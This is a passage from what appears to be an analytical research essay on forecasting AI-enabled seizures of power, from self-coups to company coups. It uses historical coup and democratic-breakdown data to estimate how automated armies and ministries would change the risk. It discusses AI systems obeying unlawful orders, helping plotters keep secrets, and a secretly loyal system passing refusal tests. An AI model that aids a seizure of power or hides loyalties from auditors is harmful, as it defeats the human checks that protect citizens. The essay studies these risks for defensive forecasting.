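The forecaster now has to estimate only how likely an automated force is to support the leader. A 10 percent success rate requires about a 12.5 percent chance of support, and a 50 percent success rate requires about 62.5 percent. The illustration's higher success rate is therefore correct only if automation would make armed support five times as likely.

Pion-Berlin and his colleagues also describe what that support depended on in the United States. In June 2020, General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, walked with Trump through a square that police had just cleared of peaceful protesters. He later apologized in public without clearing it with the White House. On 12 January 2021, six days after the attack on the Capitol, Milley and the heads of the armed services told their troops that Joe Biden would be inaugurated. Machines would not reconsider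 their role as Milley did unless their designers had built in limits, so the old and new conditions differ at this point in the diagram.

Other parts of the diagram seem more stable. All nine self-coups followed trouble with a legislature, an election or a high court. Pion-Berlin and colleagues cite the political scientist Gretchen Helmke, who argues that leaders are more likely to attempt a self-coup when the stakes are high and they see no chance of a deal with the legislature. AI would not obviously make such conflicts less common.

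It is less certain that support leads to success. When soldiers join a leader, other people take it as a sign that he is winning, and they may not draw the same conclusion from machines that do what their software tells them. Support wasn't always enough even with soldiers. El Salvador's President Bukele entered the legislature with about 50 armed soldiers and police and threatened to dissolve it, but he withdrew the threat after the Supreme Court ruled against him. Leaders with the army's support may also have been stronger in other ways, and nine cases are too few to separate these effects well.

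### The record as a floor

A forecaster who distrusts every correction could treat the historical hazard as a minimum. If AI only adds new ways to seize power and leaves the old ones as they were, the combined hazard is

1 − (1 − h_old) × (1 − h_new),

which is never lower than h_old. Treisman's Polity estimate for the United States, 0.0004 a year, would then be a floor of about 1.2 percent over thirty years.

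Even a low minimum estimate of the risk can settle some decisions. Suppose, as before, that a seizure would do a thousand times as much harm as a safeguard costs. A safeguard that prevents one seizure in ten would lower a 1.2 percent risk by 0.12 percentage points, just enough to be worth buying. A forecaster who expects AI to raise the risk has a stronger reason to buy it, and doesn't have to estimate by how much.

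The historical figure is a floor only if the old ways of seizing power stay as open as they were. If machines refused unlawful orders more reliably than soldiers do, some of those ways would close, and the risk could fall below the historical figure. This is unlikely while armies still rely mostly on people, so the floor is more useful for the next few years than for the middle of the century.

The record of old democracies also sets no lower limit on their risk of breakdown, because it contains no breakdowns. Treisman's estimate is above zero because his model also draws on breakdowns in younger and poorer countries. Using his estimate as a floor therefore assumes that those breakdowns are evidence about the risk in old democracies.

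### The record as a set of warning signs

The record could also show which conditions tend to come before a breakdown, even if its frequencies no longer apply. Skeptonomics asks how far a president who won't commit to accepting an election result should raise its estimate of 0.2 to 1 percent a year. In terms of odds,

new odds = old odds × P(sign | breakdown) ÷ P(sign | no breakdown).

To raise the probability of breakdown from 0.2 percent to 5 percent, a warning sign has to be about 26 times as common before breakdowns as in other years. To raise it from 1 percent to 10 percent, the sign has to be 11 times as common. A sign that came before 90 percent of breakdowns could therefore appear in only about 3 percent of safe years in the first case and 8 percent in the second. Polarization is more common than that in old democracies, but a president's refusal to commit to accepting an election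 result may be rare enough.

Warning signs can help identify which countries are most at risk even when the predicted rate of breakdown is wrong. Treisman's simple V-Dem model predicted far too few breakdowns but ranked countries by risk fairly well. He also listed the twenty "free" countries most likely to lose that Freedom House rating, and all five that lost it over the following two years were on the list. The same test on the Lexical Index identified only two of four breakdowns.

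Helmke argues that leaders whose party is in the minority and who can't build a coalition have more reason to attempt a self-coup, and anyone can check whether a leader is in that position. On this argument, the opposition's control of Congress after the American midterms both strengthens a check on the president and gives him a motive to get around it.

Some warning signs would become unreliable if machines replaced people. Chin and Wright report that most failed self-coups failed because military and party elites deserted the leader, so one sign of danger is a leader trying to win the personal loyalty of generals. Pion-Berlin and colleagues cite a count of 46 incidents of friction between civilian leaders and the armed forces in Trump's first term. A leader with an obedient automated army would not need to court or bully generals, so there might be fewer such incidents as the danger grew,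 and a forecaster who relied on them would be falsely reassured.

### Whether the multiplier does all the work

A critic could object that a repaired estimate depends very little on history. The forecaster takes a hazard of 0.1 percent a year from the record and multiplies it by whatever number she thinks is right for AI. Multiplying by a fifth gives a risk of 0.6 percent over thirty years, and multiplying by fifty gives 79 percent. A forecaster who thinks AI coups are far-fetched and one who thinks they are likely could start from the same base rate and each confirm the view they already held, and the base rate might make their guesses look like measurements.

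The critic is right about the numbers. For old democracies, the historical evidence is consistent with a hazard between Treisman's 0.04 percent a year and an upper limit of 0.34 percent, a factor of about nine. The highest multiplier in the critic's example is 250 times the lowest, so better historical data would do little to narrow the range of the final estimate.

Estimating the attempt rate and the success rate separately is still useful, because it helps forecasters find the source of a disagreement, which is hard to do from final probabilities alone. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a seizure of power over thirty years at 3 percent and another puts it at 14 percent. If both accept an attempt rate of 1 percent a year, they disagree about the success rate. The nine self-coups suggest that they should then discuss how likely an automated army is to support a president, and the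 army's rules and the behavior of its machines will provide evidence about that.

The historical record can also expose contradictions. Chin and Wright's success rate of more than 80 percent is incompatible with the claim that AI would make each attempt five times as likely to succeed, since that would put the rate above 400 percent. Anyone making that claim would have to argue that the rate for the country in question is much lower, or that AI would instead increase the number of attempts.

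Splitting a forecast into parts helps only if there is some evidence about the parts. Davidson's two 40 percent guesses about a company coup are easier to examine because he stated them separately, but past cases provide little evidence about either.

### Elected leaders and company executives

Repair works best for executive aggrandizement. *How democracies prevail* (Boese et al., 2021) separates the start of a substantial democratic decline from the breakdown that may follow. It counts 59 such declines after the Cold War and finds that only one democracy in five avoided breakdown once a decline had begun. If there were about 90 democracies a year between 1993 and 2019, roughly 2.4 percent of them began to decline each year. Multiplying by four-fifths, the share that ended in breakdown, gives a hazard of about 1.9 percent a year, within the 1.2 to 2.2 percent range implied by Treisman's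 totals.

These figures limit how much AI could raise the chance of breakdown once a decline has begun. If 80 percent of declining democracies break down anyway, AI can raise that share by 20 percentage points at most. It could have a larger effect on how many declines begin, or on how long the resulting autocracies last. The risk could rise more in countries with stronger protections, because their chance of breakdown starts lower.

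The two stages also have different causes. Boese and colleagues find that economic development is associated with a lower chance that decline begins, but not with a better chance that democracy survives after decline has begun. If Nord and colleagues are right that American democracy is already declining, the country's wealth is less reassuring than it was. In *Deterring Dictatorship* (2020), an earlier version of the study, Boese, Edgell and colleagues link survival at that stage to a long democratic history, lasting judicial constraints and democratic neighbours. The United States is strong on all three, although Croissant and Lott found that courts made no difference once decline had begun.

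AI could weaken the link between courts and a democracy's survival more than the link between a country's democratic history and its democracy's survival. Forecasters can't apply the finding about courts to a government run by machines until they know whether those machines would enforce court rulings.

The high rate of breakdown seems to conflict with Nord and colleagues' finding that countries have reversed about 70 percent of recent declines. Part of the explanation may be that some countries recovered only after democracy had broken down. Nord and Lindberg (2025) describe recovery as the most common kind of democratic resilience and say that resistance seems most important within one electoral cycle, or four to six years, of the start of the decline. That period gives people time to notice the danger and act. A forecaster who expects AI to shorten a takeover to a few months can't assume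 people would have that time.

Aggrandizement also leaves many incomplete cases to study. Our World in Data (2026) describes a V-Dem dataset of 680 episodes between 1900 and 2019 in which countries became substantially more or less democratic. About 32 percent of them ended in a change of regime.

Forecasters have almost no historical record of seizures of power by companies to repair. Powell and Thyne removed 18 events led by foreign governments or mercenaries, so their data would also leave out a chief executive who overthrew a government without help from inside the state. No AI company has yet had the means to try, and with no observations the rule of succession gives a probability of 1/2, which is only its starting assumption.

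A forecaster could still use the finding that leaders with armed support usually succeeded, but she would have to guess whether an executive would want power, whether he could hide the plan, and whether an army's machines would obey him. History is a better guide to the kinds of seizure that AI would change least than to those it would make possible for the first time.

### Testing a correction before a seizure

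Failed attempts are one source of evidence a forecaster can use to check her correction without waiting for a successful seizure. Four failures in a row have a probability of about 66 percent if the success rate is 10 percent and about 6 percent if it is 50 percent, so they would favour the lower rate by more than ten to one. Chin and Wright say that a third of the self-coup attempts on their list, about 15, happened in the past decade, so four could occur within three years. But only attempts in which AI did the work of soldiers or officials would test a claim about AI, and there have been none so far.

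Researchers also have to judge how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. An article on the news site ArcaMax warns that a future plotter in South Korea may not be held back, as President Yoon was, by low popularity and strong opposition. *Making Sense of South Korea’s Senseless Martial Law Declaration* argues that Yoon's attempt seemed clumsy at first, but that later details showed South Korea's democracy had "barely survived." Researchers who record the attempt simply as a failure will underestimate how much a more reliable force could have changed.

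A rise in attempts would be harder to interpret. Fifteen attempts in ten years among about 90 democracies is an annual rate of about 1.7 percent per country, already well above the average since 1945. Chin and Wright attribute the increase partly to weaker international punishment of coups and partly to politics centred on individual leaders, neither of which requires AI. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would have to compare countries that automate their armies and ministries with similar countries that don't.

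Uncovered plots could provide evidence of whether AI helps plotters keep secrets. If AI lets plotters recruit fewer people, governments should discover a smaller share of plots before an attempt. The Cline Center's list has 281 conspiracies and 880 attempts, so researchers could track the ratio of conspiracies to attempts. But Powell and Thyne warn that governments invent plots to justify repression, which is one reason they left plots out of their data.

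Changes in staffing can provide evidence before anyone plots to seize power. Researchers could record how many people must agree before an armed force can act, which ministries have replaced officials with software, who can change the software's instructions, and whether the legislature can inspect them. These facts would help estimate P*(support), which can't be estimated from the self-coup data.

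Armies could also test machines in ways they could not test soldiers, for example by giving a system 1,000 different unlawful orders in simulation. If it refused all of them, the upper limit on its chance of obeying such an order would be about 0.4 percent, provided the orders were a fair sample of those it would receive in a real crisis. A secretly loyal system could still pass, so the test would not replace an audit.

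Forecasters could make their corrections easier to test by stating in advance what would change their minds. For example, a forecaster might multiply the hazard by five because she expects armies to replace most soldiers with AI by 2035. She should lower that multiplier if a person still has to approve every strike in 2035. A forecaster who applies no correction because he expects governments to keep people in charge should raise his estimate if a government stops requiring that approval.
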